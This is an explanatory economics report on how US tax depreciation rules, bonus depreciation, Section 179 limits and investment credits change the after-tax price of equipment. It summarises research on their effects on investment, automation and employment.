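# How Taxes and Depreciation Rules Affect Firms' Adoption of Automation

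## How a tax rule changes the price of a machine

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. A firm considering it compares the cost of the machine with the cost of the workers, and taxes affect both. Income tax and social insurance contributions make employees more expensive. Corporate income tax makes machines more expensive too, but many governments offset much of that increase with tax breaks for investment, usually to revive spending in a recession or to keep domestic industry competitive. The US Treasury estimated that the main American tax break for equipment, as Congress revised it in 2017, would cost the federal government $285 billion between 2019 and 2028.

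Since the 1960s, economists have studied how such tax breaks affect investment. The question of whether the breaks also push firms to replace workers is newer. It drew wide attention as industrial robots spread and public figures such as Bill Gates suggested taxing robots, and AI has since raised the same question for office work. Answering it for a particular rule requires first knowing how much the rule changes the price a firm pays.

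### Deductions and credits

A company pays corporate income tax on its profit, which is revenue minus costs. It can subtract wages and advertising in the year it pays for them. A machine lasts for years, so tax law usually makes the firm spread the cost over a fixed schedule. The amount the firm may subtract each year is called the depreciation deduction. The British equivalent is the capital allowance, which covers both equipment and buildings.

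In *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, Zwick and Mahon (2017) give the example of a firm that buys $1 million of computers. US law puts computers on a "five-year" schedule, which in practice covers six tax years because the first counts as half a year. The table shows their figures, in thousands of dollars deducted, and adds a column for a firm that deducts the full cost at once.

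| Year | Ordinary schedule | With 50 percent bonus | Full expensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 320 | 160 | 0 |
| 2 | 192 | 96 | 0 |
| 3 | 115 | 57.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 115 | 57.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 58 | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Value today at 7 percent | 890 | 945 | 1,000 |

The totals are the same in every column. At a tax rate of 35 percent, the US rate until 2017, the firm eventually saves $350,000 whichever schedule it follows. Only the timing differs, and timing matters because a firm can invest a dollar it has today, or repay debt with it. Economists allow for this by discounting. If D₀ is the deduction in the year of purchase, D₁ the deduction a year later and so on, all per dollar of cost, and r is the yearly discount rate, then the present value of the deductions is

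z = D₀ + D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + …

At a 7 percent discount rate, z is about 0.89 for the computers, so the ordinary schedule gives the firm tax savings worth $311,000 in today's money, not $350,000.

Bonus depreciation closes part of this gap. The firm deducts a share θ of the cost in the first year and the rest on the ordinary schedule, which raises z to θ + (1 − θ)z. The U.S. Congress has set θ at 30, 50 and 100 percent at different times. A 2025 law made the 100 percent bonus, known as full expensing, permanent for equipment and software (Congressional Research Service, *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, 2025).

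Unlike a depreciation deduction, an investment tax credit cuts the tax bill itself by a share of the machine's cost, and the firm normally keeps its depreciation deductions as well. A small credit can therefore save a firm as much as a much larger bonus deduction. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, compares the two for an investment of 100,000 that a firm writes off in ten equal yearly parts, with a tax rate of 24 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent. Bonus depreciation of 40 percent adds about 1,800 to the present value of the firm's tax savings, while a 3 percent credit adds 3,000.

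### The after-tax price

One number can hold all of this. Let t be the tax rate, c the credit as a share of the machine's cost, and z the present value of the deductions on one unit of cost. Then

after-tax price = (1 − c − tz) / (1 − t)

The numerator is the cost to the firm of one dollar of machinery once it has collected the credit and the value of the deductions. The denominator is the cost to the firm of one dollar of anything it deducts at once, such as wages. A result of 1 means that the corporate tax treats the machine exactly as it treats wages. Above 1, the tax weighs more heavily on the machine; below 1, it favors the machine. (Payroll taxes do not enter here. They raise the cost of labor separately.)

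For the five-year equipment, with z at 0.89 and no credit, the price at today's US corporate rate of 21 percent is (1 − 0.21 × 0.89)/0.79, or about 1.029. Full expensing raises z to 1 and lowers the price to 1, a cut of just under 3 percent. At the old 35 percent rate, the price starts at about 1.059 and full expensing cuts it by about 5.6 percent. When Congress lowered the tax rate in 2017, it roughly halved the benefit of full expensing for this equipment, because a deduction saves the firm the tax rate times the amount deducted. Chodorow-Reich (2026), in *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes*, finds that full expensing cuts the price of US equipment in general by a similar amount, about 2.4 percent, at current rates. A credit loses less of its effect when the tax rate falls. At 21 percent, a credit of only 2 percent cuts the price of the five-year equipment by about 2.5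 percent.

The length of the depreciation schedule and the discount rate both matter as much as the tax rate. At the 21 percent tax rate, full expensing cuts the price of a machine by about 6 percent if the firm would otherwise write it off in ten equal yearly parts. The discount rate cannot be observed directly. At a 3 percent discount rate, expensing cuts the price of five-year equipment by only about 1.3 percent, but at 20 percent it cuts the price by more than 6 percent. A financially constrained firm, which cannot easily borrow and depends on cash in hand, may well behave as if its discount rate were close to 20 percent. In Zwick and Mahon's example, 50 percent bonus depreciation at a 35 percent tax rate is worth only $20,000 in present value, but it gives the firm $140,000 more cash in the year of purchase.

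A firm with no taxable profit has no tax bill to reduce, so it must carry the deductions forward. If it expects its first taxable profit three years after the purchase, most of its deductions under the ordinary schedule would have accumulated by then anyway, and full expensing raises z by about 0.01 instead of 0.11. The use of credits can be delayed in the same way. In South Korea, according to Braun, firms may carry an unused automation credit forward for up to five years. Zwick and Mahon found no detectable response to bonus depreciation among firms without taxable profit.

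The formula also takes the machine's list price as given. Chodorow-Reich multiplies the after-tax price, which he calls the tax term, by the list price and by the yearly cost of holding the machine (the return investors require plus wear and tear). This gives the user cost of capital, in effect the rent a firm pays itself for using its own equipment. A 1 percent fall in the tax term lowers the user cost by 1 percent only if list prices and interest rates stay the same, which they do not always do. Zwick and Mahon cite earlier work by Austan Goolsbee, who found that equipment prices rose when the United States made its investment tax credit more generous, leaving buyers with less of the benefit. Researchers who studied the first round of bonus depreciation found no such rise.

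### Price elasticity, substitution and scale

Price elasticity is the percentage change in purchases that follows a 1 percent change in the after-tax price. If full expensing takes 2.8 percent off the price and purchases rise by 5.6 percent, the elasticity is 2. (Strictly it is −2, because purchases rise when the price falls, but this report omits the minus sign.) The following sections express each case as an elasticity, because a 10 percent rise in investment is a much stronger response to a 1 percent price cut than to a 6 percent cut.

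Published elasticities vary widely, and much of the variation comes from researchers using the same name for different measures. Zwick and Mahon report 7.2 for the average firm, but 1.6 from the same tax returns when they measure purchases as a share of the capital a firm already owns. The Congressional Research Service uses 0.6 as its midpoint when it predicts the effect of the 2025 law.

When equipment becomes cheaper, a firm uses more machines and fewer workers for each unit it produces, which is the substitution effect. Its costs also fall, so it can charge less, sell more and need more of everything, including workers, which is the scale effect. Suppose equipment makes up a fifth of a firm's costs and becomes 5 percent cheaper. Total costs fall by about 1 percent. If the firm passes that saving on and customers buy 3 percent more, the scale effect raises employment by 3 percent. If the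 firm can swap machines for workers only moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), it needs about 0.5 percent fewer workers per unit, so employment rises by about 2.5 percent overall. If customers bought only 0.3 percent more, employment would fall by about 0.2 percent.

Theory alone cannot settle whether a tax break for machines reduces employment, because the effect depends on how easily machines replace the workers in question and how much more the firm can sell. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) attributed about 90 percent of the employment effect of bonus depreciation at American factories to scale, meaning that the factories produced more.

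Chodorow-Reich shows that the same distinction explains many of the conflicting elasticities. Some researchers hold the firm's output fixed and so measure only substitution, while others let output grow. In his example, 1 percent more capital raises a firm's revenue by 0.25 percent, and 1 percent more labor raises it by 0.65 percent. If the firm's output stays the same, its capital rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in the user cost. If output can grow, the added capital raises output, which in turn calls for more capital, and the total rise is 3.5 percent. The elasticity also depends on when it is measured. With typical costs of installing new equipment, a 2.4 percent price cut raises the same firm's purchases by about 12 percent in the first year, an elasticity of 5. Purchases then settle at about 8 percent above their old level, an elasticity of 3.5.

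### Comparing firms before and after a reform

Congress introduced bonus depreciation in two recessions, when investment was falling for other reasons, so a plain before-and-after comparison would mostly measure the effect of the recession. Researchers instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among firms a reform affected with the change among similar firms it affected less or not at all. Bonus depreciation benefits firms in industries that buy slowly written-off equipment, such as telephone lines, more than firms that mainly buy computers. If purchases fall by 2 percent in the first group and by 12 percent in the second, researchers attribute the 10-point gap to the tax rule. Dividing that gap by the difference in the two groups' price cuts gives an elasticity. The method assumes that purchases in both groups would have changed in parallel without the reform. Researchers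 check this by looking at earlier years and at spending the rule does not cover. Zwick and Mahon, for instance, found no clear effect on buildings, which mostly did not qualify for the bonus.

The method's main weakness is that it measures only differences between firms. It misses effects that reach all firms alike, such as higher wages, higher interest rates and more expensive machines. It also can't distinguish new business from business that one firm took from another. Equitable Growth's *New economic analyses of the 2017 Trump tax cuts find mixed effects* illustrates the problem with two firms. If Firm A gets a large tax cut and Firm B gets none, A should invest more than B, but the country as a whole need not invest more. Chodorow-Reich calls this the "missing intercept". He estimates that once an economy runs short of workers to operate the extra machines, the long-run elasticity of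 its capital stock falls from the 3 or more seen for single firms to between 0.65 and 1.7. *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that firms with the average tax change under the 2017 law raised their domestic investment by 20 percent, while in its model the country's capital stock grows by only 7 percent in the long run. Investment is a flow and capital is a stock, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show exactly how much of the firm-level effect is lost nationally. Still, a firm-level elasticity is better read as a rough upper bound on the national one than as an estimate of it.

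### Equipment is not the same as automation

Most depreciation rules don't distinguish between a welding robot and a delivery truck, so a firm that buys more equipment after a tax cut may be automating, or it may be adding vehicles and machine tools for workers it is about to hire. *Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023) puts robots at almost 2 percent of capital spending in manufacturing and about 0.3 percent across the whole economy, in a sample of developed countries. Firms could therefore double their robot purchases with little effect on total equipment spending, which could also rise by a tenth with no increase in robot purchases.

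Direct counts of robots are coarse. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, collects sales reports from manufacturers that cover over 90 percent of the world market. The reports give the number of robots by country, industry and year, but not by buyer, and the federation supplies only an approximate average price. It counts only machines that firms can reprogram for several tasks and that need no human operator, which excludes cranes and elevators. To estimate how many robots a town has, researchers usually divide up each industry's robots according to where its workers are. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) shows that some places have far more robots than their mix of industries would suggest, so this method undercounts robots there.

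Data on individual firms are scarcer. Researchers in several countries have used customs records of imported robots, which miss robots bought domestically. The US Census Bureau asked factories about robots in its annual manufacturing survey only from 2018 to 2020. About a tenth of the plants had robots in 2018, and many firms' answers did not match their answers to another Bureau survey. Tax returns and company accounts, the usual sources for studies of tax breaks, seldom list robots. Braun had robot counts for Korean industries but not for individual firms, and used firms' total investment in fixed assets instead.

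Software is even harder to generalize about because its tax treatment depends on how a firm gets it. If the firm buys the software, a depreciation rule applies. If the firm pays its own programmers to write it, US law treats the cost as research. If the firm rents it by the month, it deducts the fee at once, like wages, so the after-tax price is already 1 and faster depreciation does not change the firm's own tax bill.

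## Bonus depreciation in the United States, 2001 to 2024

Congress passed bonus depreciation in early 2002, just after a recession, and backdated it to late 2001 so that firms would not delay purchases while waiting for the vote. The first version let firms deduct 30 percent of the cost of new equipment in the year of purchase. Congress raised the rate to 50 percent in 2003 and let the rule expire at the end of 2004. It brought the 50 percent rate back in 2008, during the next recession, and raised it to 100 percent for equipment bought from September 2010 to the end of 2011. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act set the rate at 100 percent for equipment bought after September 27, 2017, with a phase-down of 20 percentage points a year from 2023. A 2025 law ended the phase-down.

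The table shows how these changes affected the after-tax price of five-year equipment, such as computers, assuming a 7 percent discount rate and the top corporate tax rate.

| Period | First-year bonus | Tax rate | After-tax price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late 2001 | none | 35% | 1.059 |
| Late 2001 to 2002 | 30% | 35% | 1.042 |
| 2003 to 2004 | 50% | 35% | 1.030 |
| 2005 to 2007 | none | 35% | 1.059 |
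| 2008 to September 2010 | 50% | 35% | 1.030 |
| September 2010 to 2011 | 100% | 35% | 1.000 |
| 2012 to September 2017 | 50% | 35% | 1.030 |
| September 2017 to 2022 | 100% | 21% from 2018 | 1.000 |
| 2023 | 80% | 21% | 1.006 |
| 2024 | 60% | 21% | 1.012 |

Even the largest change, between 2007 and 2011, lowered the price by less than 6 percent. The 2017 act lowered it by only about 3 percent because firms already had the 50 percent bonus. Roughly half of that reduction came from the lower tax rate. By 2024 the phase-down had raised the price by only 1.2 percent, a change whose effect would be hard to detect amid ordinary swings in investment.

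### How much more equipment firms bought

Zwick and Mahon studied the first two rounds of the policy using corporate tax returns from 1993 to 2010. Half of the 128,151 firms in their sample are smaller than any company in Compustat, the database of listed companies that most earlier researchers used. Zwick and Mahon ranked industries by z, the present value of the deductions on a dollar of equipment under the ordinary schedule. Car dealers, food manufacturers and telecommunications companies buy equipment that is written off slowly, so they have a low z and the bonus helped them most. Professional services firms, building contractors and computer makers have a high z and gained less.

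Their main equation relates the logarithm of a firm's equipment purchases to its industry's z in that year, with a separate constant for each firm and each year. The firm constants remove permanent differences between firms, and the year constants remove effects shared by all firms in a given year, including those of the recessions. The estimated coefficient on z is 3.69, so one more cent of present value per dollar of equipment is associated with about 3.7 percent more purchases. Bonus depreciation raised z by 4.8 cents on average in the first round and by 7.8 cents in the second.

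Converting this to a price elasticity requires the numerator of the after-tax price, 1 − tz, which is about 0.68 when t is 0.35 and z is around 0.9. Raising z by one cent lowers the numerator by 0.35 cents, or 0.51 percent. Purchases therefore rise by 3.69 percent for each 0.51 percent fall in the price, an elasticity of 7.2.

That figure gives a small family company the same weight as a large manufacturer, although the largest 5 percent of firms in the sample make 62 percent of the purchases. When Zwick and Mahon estimated the response separately for 20 size groups and weighted each by its purchases, the coefficient fell to 2.89, which implies increases of 13.8 percent in the first round and 22.7 percent in the second. After adjusting for partnerships, sole proprietors and smaller corporations outside the sample, many of which were less likely to claim the bonus, they estimated that eligible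 investment rose by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010, or about $74 billion and $135 billion a year. These headline estimates imply an elasticity of a little over 4.

The next table applies the same conversion to the other groups in the study.

| Group of firms | Coefficient on z | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Average firm | 3.69 | 7.2 |
| Smallest 30 percent by sales | 6.29 | 12.3 |
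| Largest 30 percent by sales | 3.22 | 6.3 |
| Paid no dividends before the policy | 5.98 | 11.7 |
| Paid dividends | 3.67 | 7.2 |
| Little cash for their size | 7.21 | 14.1 |
| Ample cash for their size | 2.76 | 5.4 |
| Weighted by purchases | 2.89 | 5.6 |
| Largest 5 percent | 2.27 | 4.4 |

Small firms, firms that pay no dividends and firms with little cash respond about twice as strongly as large firms, dividend payers and firms with plenty of cash, as expected if many of them are financially constrained. The study also found that firms bought the extra equipment partly with new debt and became less likely to pay dividends, which fits this explanation. Among profitable firms with past losses to deduct, those with few such losses responded almost three times as strongly as those with many, because firms with many losses had less tax left for the bonus to reduce.

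Financial constraints may not be the whole explanation. Some firms replace equipment only every few years because each replacement is disruptive, and a small tax break can persuade a firm that was already close to replacing its equipment. Some managers may also misjudge the size of the break. Zwick and Mahon describe an equipment finance company's online calculator that measured the tax saving from a purchase against no deduction, rather than against the ordinary depreciation schedule.

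The elasticity of 7.2 assumes a 7 percent discount rate. At 20 percent, the price cut from bonus depreciation is more than twice as large, and the same purchases imply an elasticity of a little over 3. An elasticity estimated from bonus depreciation may therefore overstate the response to a subsidy or tax that changes the price directly, without changing when firms receive cash.

Earlier studies, mostly of listed companies, found much weaker responses. A 2002 survey by Kevin Hassett and Glenn Hubbard put the consensus between 0.5 and 1, compared with Zwick and Mahon's 1.6 for purchases as a share of existing capital. The largest firms in Zwick and Mahon's data fall within the older range, so much of the disagreement comes from which firms the studies covered.

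### Checking the investment estimate

The estimate would be too high if industries whose equipment is written off slowly were doing better for other reasons. But two industries in the group that gained most from the bonus did unusually badly, telecommunications in the first recession and real estate in the second, which should have made the estimate too low. Zwick and Mahon also repeated the comparison for each of the five recessions before 2001, as if Congress had introduced the bonus then. In four of them, the industries that would have gained most did no better than the others, or did worse. The exception was the recession that began in 1973, when the government was making its tax breaks for investment more generous.

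A second possibility is that firms bought the same equipment sooner. Zwick and Mahon tested this by adding the value of z from two years earlier to their equation. If firms had merely moved purchases forward, generous depreciation rules in one year would lower purchases two years later. The coefficient on the earlier z is −0.86, against 4.22 for the current one, so about a fifth of the extra purchases may have come out of later years. The margin of error allows for anything from no shifting to about half.

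Firms pay attention to dates and thresholds in the tax rules. A separate rule, Section 179, lets smaller firms deduct the whole cost of equipment at once up to a yearly limit, which Congress raised in steps from $25,000 before 2003 to $500,000 in 2010. The number of firms reporting purchases within $250 of the limit was 5 to 15 times what the surrounding pattern would predict, and this cluster moved each time Congress changed the limit. Firms without taxable profit did not cluster there. Some of the clustering probably comes from firms shifting purchases across the end of a tax year or reporting them selectively, so it is better evidence that firms know the rules than that the rules lead them to buy more equipment.

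Rising equipment prices could also inflate the estimate, because tax returns record dollars spent, not machines bought. If sellers raised prices most for the equipment that the bonus favored, part of the measured increase would be higher prices. The research on the first round that found no price rise is evidence against this for 2001 to 2004. That result might not hold in a boom, when equipment makers have less spare capacity than they did then.

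### Jobs in counties

Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, warned in 2010 that bonus depreciation would "subsidize companies to cut even more jobs". Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, tested this claim by comparing American counties. They measured each county's exposure as the share of its workers in 2001 employed in the third of industries with the slowest write-offs. Exposure varied widely even within a state. In New Jersey, it was 16 percent in Hunterdon County and 56 percent in Atlantic County. They then tracked employment and earnings from 1997 to 2012, comparing counties within the same state and broad industry.

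Before 2002, employment moved in parallel in counties with more and less exposure to bonus depreciation. Afterwards, it grew faster in the more exposed counties. From 2003 to 2012, employment in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure was on average 2.1 percent higher than if it had followed the same path as in a county at the 25th percentile. By the same comparison, total earnings rose by 1.9 percent and earnings per worker fell by 0.5 percent. The fall in earnings per worker could reflect lower wages, shorter hours or more hiring into low-paid jobs.

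The extra jobs in exposed counties appeared between 2002 and 2005. When the bonus returned in 2008, firms responded with at least as much extra investment as before, but these counties gained no further jobs, and their earlier advantage in total earnings had almost disappeared by 2012. Garrett and colleagues suggest that firms saw the first bonus as temporary and used it to replace old equipment or bring forward projects that needed workers. By the second round, firms may have expected equipment to stay cheap and so shifted toward methods that use more machines and fewer people. But the same pattern would also appear if the policy had raised employment once, to a lasting higher level.

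The study has one result specifically on automation, for industries with many workers in occupations that David Autor, an economist at MIT, had classified as shrinking fastest between 2007 and 2012. In these industries, exposed counties gained more jobs than others in the early years and then lost them faster after 2006. This is the best sign in the county data that tax-favored machines eventually replaced people, but it is weak because the classification depends on which occupations shrank during those same years. Another weakness is that a third of the jobs in the long-lived-equipment industries are in hotels and restaurants, where new equipment often means a bigger kitchen.

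Garrett and colleagues did not measure equipment purchases, so their study does not give the usual price elasticity, but their estimate of total jobs allows a rough equivalent for employment. They multiply the effect of exposure by its average level across the country to get 6.24 million jobs, or 5.7 percent of employment in 2001. The policy cut the price of equipment by an average of 2.25 percent over the period, so employment would have risen by about 2.5 percent for each 1 percent cut in price. That is very large for a policy that works through equipment alone, and it assumes that counties with no exposure gained nothing and that no other county lost workers. Garrett and colleagues caution that their method cannot show whether national employment rose or fell.

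Their estimate of the cost per job uses the same total of 6.24 million jobs. Using the Treasury's figure for lost revenue, $311 billion over ten years, each job cost about $50,000. The Treasury compares the bonus with a schedule that follows how fast equipment wears out, which is slower than the ordinary tax schedule. Measured against the ordinary schedule, the loss is $124 billion and each job cost just under $20,000. Estimates for other kinds of government spending are around $30,000 per job. If some of the 6.24 million jobs moved between counties, the cost per new job would be higher.

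### Jobs in factories

Machines seem most likely to replace workers in factories. Curtis and colleagues used confidential Census Bureau records on the investment, capital, workers and output of American manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011, following the same plants over time. They compared the third of plants that stood to gain most from the bonus with the other two thirds.

After the policy began, the favored plants invested 15.8 percent more each year than the others. By 2011 their capital stock was 7.8 percent larger relative to that of the other plants. This is further evidence that firms did not just buy earlier, since moving purchases forward a year or two would not leave a plant with more capital a decade later. Employment rose by 9.5 percent overall, by 11.5 percent among production workers, who operate the machinery, and by 8.1 percent among other employees.

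Neither wages nor productivity improved. Average earnings at the favored plants fell by 2.7 percent, entirely because the plants hired more workers who were young, less educated, female, Black or Hispanic. The data rule out a rise in average earnings of more than 1.7 percent. The plants produced more because they used more of every input.

Curtis and colleagues then estimated how much of the employment gain came from scale and how much from substitution. In their model the scale effect raises every input in the same proportion, while substitution changes only the mix. When output is held constant, a plant that minimizes its costs can add one input only by cutting another, and for small changes the value of what it adds equals the value of what it drops. The substitution effects therefore cancel when each is weighted by the input's share of costs, and what remains is the scale effect:

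scale effect = s₁ × (change in capital) + s₂ × (change in production workers) + s₃ × (change in other workers)

A calculation using cost shares implies that scale alone would have raised employment by 10 percent. The number of production workers rose by 11.5 percent, so substitution added about 1.5 percentage points. The number of other employees rose by 8.1 percent, about 2 points less than scale alone implies, so the new equipment replaced some of them. The elasticity of substitution between capital and production workers is −0.44. A negative value means that when capital becomes cheaper, a plant uses more production workers per unit of output. Values above 0.13 are statistically rejected. For other workers the elasticity is 0.73, which indicates moderate replacement.

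This result goes against the usual view that machines replace people on the factory floor and help people in the office. Two other findings support the result. The bonus raised investment more where labor was cheap, such as in states whose laws weaken unions, as one would expect if plants need workers to run new machines. The effect on employment was also larger in industries more likely to adopt robots.

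Capital grew by 7.8 percent, less than the scale effect of 10 percent, and the favored plants ended up with slightly less capital per worker. This is unexpected because capital became cheaper, so it should have grown by at least as much as the scale effect, with substitution adding to it. Part of the reason may be that the 7.8 percent covers all capital, including buildings that did not qualify for the bonus. Measurement error may account for the rest. Until someone explains the gap, the estimate that production workers and machines are complements is less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests.

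The implied price elasticity raises a similar doubt. Both groups of plants received the bonus, so the 15.8 percent gap in investment must be compared with the difference between their price cuts. In Zwick and Mahon's data, an industry near the bottom of the ranking had a z of 0.866 and one near the top 0.895. A 50 percent bonus would cut the price of investment only about 0.7 percent more for the first industry than for the second. If the gap between the two groups of plants was similar, the elasticity would be about 20, or still above 10 with a 20 percent discount rate. These figures are rough, because the spread of z within manufacturing may differ from the spread across all industries, but no plausible price response is that strong. Extra cash must have caused much of the gap in investment, or the favored plants had some other advantage.

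Favored plants and other plants followed parallel trends before 2001, and the result survives controls for import competition, robot adoption and computer use. Equipment that qualified for the bonus also responded far more than capital that did not. These checks make it likely that the bonus, rather than some other advantage, raised both investment and jobs at the favored plants. How large the response is for each percentage point of price is much less certain.

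### The 2017 tax act

The 2017 act is harder to study than the earlier rounds because it introduced full expensing, lowered the corporate tax rate, and rewrote the taxation of profits earned abroad, all at the same time.

*Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2026) compares C corporations, which pay corporate income tax, with S corporations, whose owners instead pay personal income tax on the profits. The act lowered the top rate on S corporation profits from 39.6 percent to only 37 percent, or to 29.6 percent for owners who qualified for a new deduction. C and S corporations of similar size often compete in the same industry. The paper uses tax records on 49,235 firms from 2013 to 2019 and finds that C corporations increased investment, sales, employment and payrolls relative to S corporations. These relative increases were largest among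 small firms and firms that use a lot of capital.

Annual earnings did not change for the bottom 90 percent of workers within a firm, but rose for the top 10 percent, particularly managers and executives. The authors estimate that 60 percent of the income gains went to firm owners, 8 percent to executives, 32 percent to other highly paid workers and none to low-paid workers. To test whether competition for staff had spread the gains more widely, they also compared states and industries with more and less exposure to the tax cut, and found no effect on median earnings.

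The study measures the effect of the rate cut but gives almost no information about the effect of equipment prices, because both types of company received full expensing. Before the act, the price of five-year equipment was 1.030 for a C corporation and about 1.036 for an S corporation at the top rate. Afterwards it was 1 for both, so it fell slightly more for the S corporations, which invested less. The rate cut must have worked through buildings and other assets that firms cannot expense, or through the cash it left in the firm. Kennedy and colleagues find signs that both a lower cost of capital and more cash contributed. They excluded publicly traded companies, which are all C corporations, so their results do not cover the largest firms.

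The act also treated C corporations differently depending on what they bought and where they earned their profits. NBER's *Investment Effects of the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act*, by Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, uses these differences and includes large multinationals. It estimates that the act lowered the after-tax price of equipment and buildings together by about 4.4 percent for the average firm, weighted by assets, and finds that a firm with the average tax change raised its domestic investment by 20 percent. These results imply an elasticity of about 4.5, very close to Zwick and Mahon's figure for the largest firms, although some of the 20 percent came from the new rules on foreign profits.

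Their model also separates the effects of expensing from those of the rate cut. Moving from a 50 percent bonus to full expensing at the old tax rate raises the capital stock by 1.7 percent after ten years and reduces corporate tax revenue by 12.4 percent. The rate cut alone raises capital by 3.4 percent and reduces revenue by about a third. Expensing therefore adds half as much capital as the rate cut but loses little more than a third as much revenue, because a lower tax rate also rewards firms for machines they bought years ago.

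Others doubt that the act had much effect. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (Furno, 2023) found that payments to shareholders rose substantially after the act, with no major boost to investment or production, whereas capital and output grew strongly after the Kennedy administration's tax cuts of the early 1960s. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* argues that some studies' results may reflect differences in growth that existed before the act, and that some of the studies that found the largest effects measured the tax changes badly. It concludes that the literature as a whole shows no significant effect on the economy.

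The national figures cannot settle the dispute. Business investment grew by 8.9 percent between the end of 2017 and the end of 2019, 4.6 percentage points more than the Federal Reserve's staff had forecast before the act, but investment often differs from forecasts by that much. The objection about earlier growth applies most strongly to comparisons between companies that were already on different paths, and Kennedy and colleagues report that their C and S corporations had moved together before 2017. Their evidence and that of Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, which come from different samples and methods, make it hard to believe that firms did not respond. The national change could still be small even if the firms that gained most responded.

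### From favored firms to the whole economy

Zwick and Mahon estimate the bonus's national effect by assuming that the industries that gained least from it did not respond at all, and counting only the additional response of the others. By this method, the bonus raised investment by 3.9 percent in the first round and 6.0 percent in the second, an elasticity of about 1.5. They call this a lower bound because the least favored industries also received a tax cut and probably invested more as a result. The estimate would be too high, however, if the favored firms' extra demand had raised interest rates or equipment prices enough to deter other buyers.

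Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues estimate that the 2017 act would raise the capital stock of American corporations by 13 percent in the long run if wages stayed the same. But firms compete for workers to use the new capital, which raises wages and reduces the increase to 7 percent. Relative to the 4.4 percent price cut, the elasticity falls from about 3 to 1.6. Their model leaves out higher interest rates from the government's extra borrowing, which would reduce the increase further.

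The two kinds of estimate differ most on employment. In that model the number of workers in the country is fixed, so a tax break for equipment can raise wages but cannot create jobs. Garrett and colleagues treat every job gained in an exposed county as new when they calculate the cost per job. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the state of the economy. In 2009, with unemployment near 10 percent, a factory that expanded could hire people who would otherwise have had no work. In 2019, with unemployment below 4 percent, it would mostly have hired workers away from other employers.

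## State write-off limits and routine office and factory jobs

Section 179 lets firms deduct the cost of equipment and software at once, up to a yearly limit. Bonus depreciation is open to firms of any size, but Section 179 excludes large buyers because the limit falls by a dollar for every dollar of purchases above a threshold. In 2003 the limit was $100,000 and the threshold $400,000, so a firm that bought $450,000 of equipment could deduct only $50,000 under Section 179, and a firm that bought $500,000 could deduct nothing under it. The deduction also cannot exceed the firm's taxable income.

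### Why the limit differs between states

Most states also tax corporate profits, generally starting from the federal definition of taxable profit. Each time Congress raised the federal limit, every state had to decide whether to raise its own. Following the federal rule keeps tax returns simple and encourages local investment, but it reduces state revenue. Ohrn (2017), an early version of *The Effect of Tax Incentives on U.S. Manufacturing*, counted how many of the 45 states with a corporate income tax followed the federal rule.

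| Year | Federal limit | Threshold | States following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $24,000 | $200,000 | 45 |
| 2003 | $100,000 | $400,000 | 34 |
| 2007 | $125,000 | $500,000 | 34 |
| 2008 | $250,000 | $800,000 | 31 |
| 2010 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | 28 |

Congress raised the limit again, to $1 million for 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Section 179 and Section 168(k) Expensing Allowances*, and to $2.5 million in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation.

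A state's write-off limit changes a firm's costs only slightly. At the median state income tax rate of about 6 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, deducting $1,000 of computers at once instead of on the ordinary schedule saves $9.10 in present value. A firm that uses all of a $250,000 increase in the limit therefore saves about $2,300.

### Routine and skilled jobs at small businesses

Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, used differences in state write-off limits to study which jobs change when equipment becomes cheaper. They compared workplaces in states that raised their limits with workplaces in states that did not. Because the two groups of states could differ in other ways, they also compared workplaces small enough to use the deduction with workplaces too large for it. They estimated how much more eligible workplaces changed, relative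 to ineligible ones, in states that raised their limits than in states that did not. They matched workplaces by size, year and narrowly defined industry.

The researchers had no data on each workplace's equipment spending, so they estimated it from the number of employees and the industry's average spending per worker. Data on computers came from a commercial survey that covered about 500,000 workplaces before 2010 and 3.2 million afterwards. Data on jobs came from confidential Bureau of Labor Statistics records, which break down the staff of 1.2 million workplaces into more than 800 occupations. The Bureau surveys each workplace once every three years, so the changes in employment cover three-year periods.

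To define a routine job, Tuzel and Zhang used the Labor Department's ratings of the tasks in each occupation:

routine score = ln(routine tasks) − ln(abstract tasks) − ln(manual tasks)

"Manual" here means physical work that does not follow a fixed procedure, such as driving. Workers with scores in the top fifth each year count as routine, including bank tellers, assemblers, cashiers and tax preparers. Other workers count as skilled if their occupations require a college degree or at least two years of related experience, such as managers and engineers. The remaining workers, about 40 percent of the total, include drivers and janitors.

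Tuzel and Zhang's 2018 draft estimates the effects of a $250,000 increase in a state's limit, the size of the increase many states made in 2010. Eligible workplaces increased their number of computers by 1.7 percent a year more than the comparison group, and their computers per worker by 3.4 percent. In a separate survey of small businesses, the same increase made a firm about 2.3 percentage points more likely to have bought equipment in the previous six months. It had no clear effect on leases, land purchases or building improvements, which do not qualify for the deduction.

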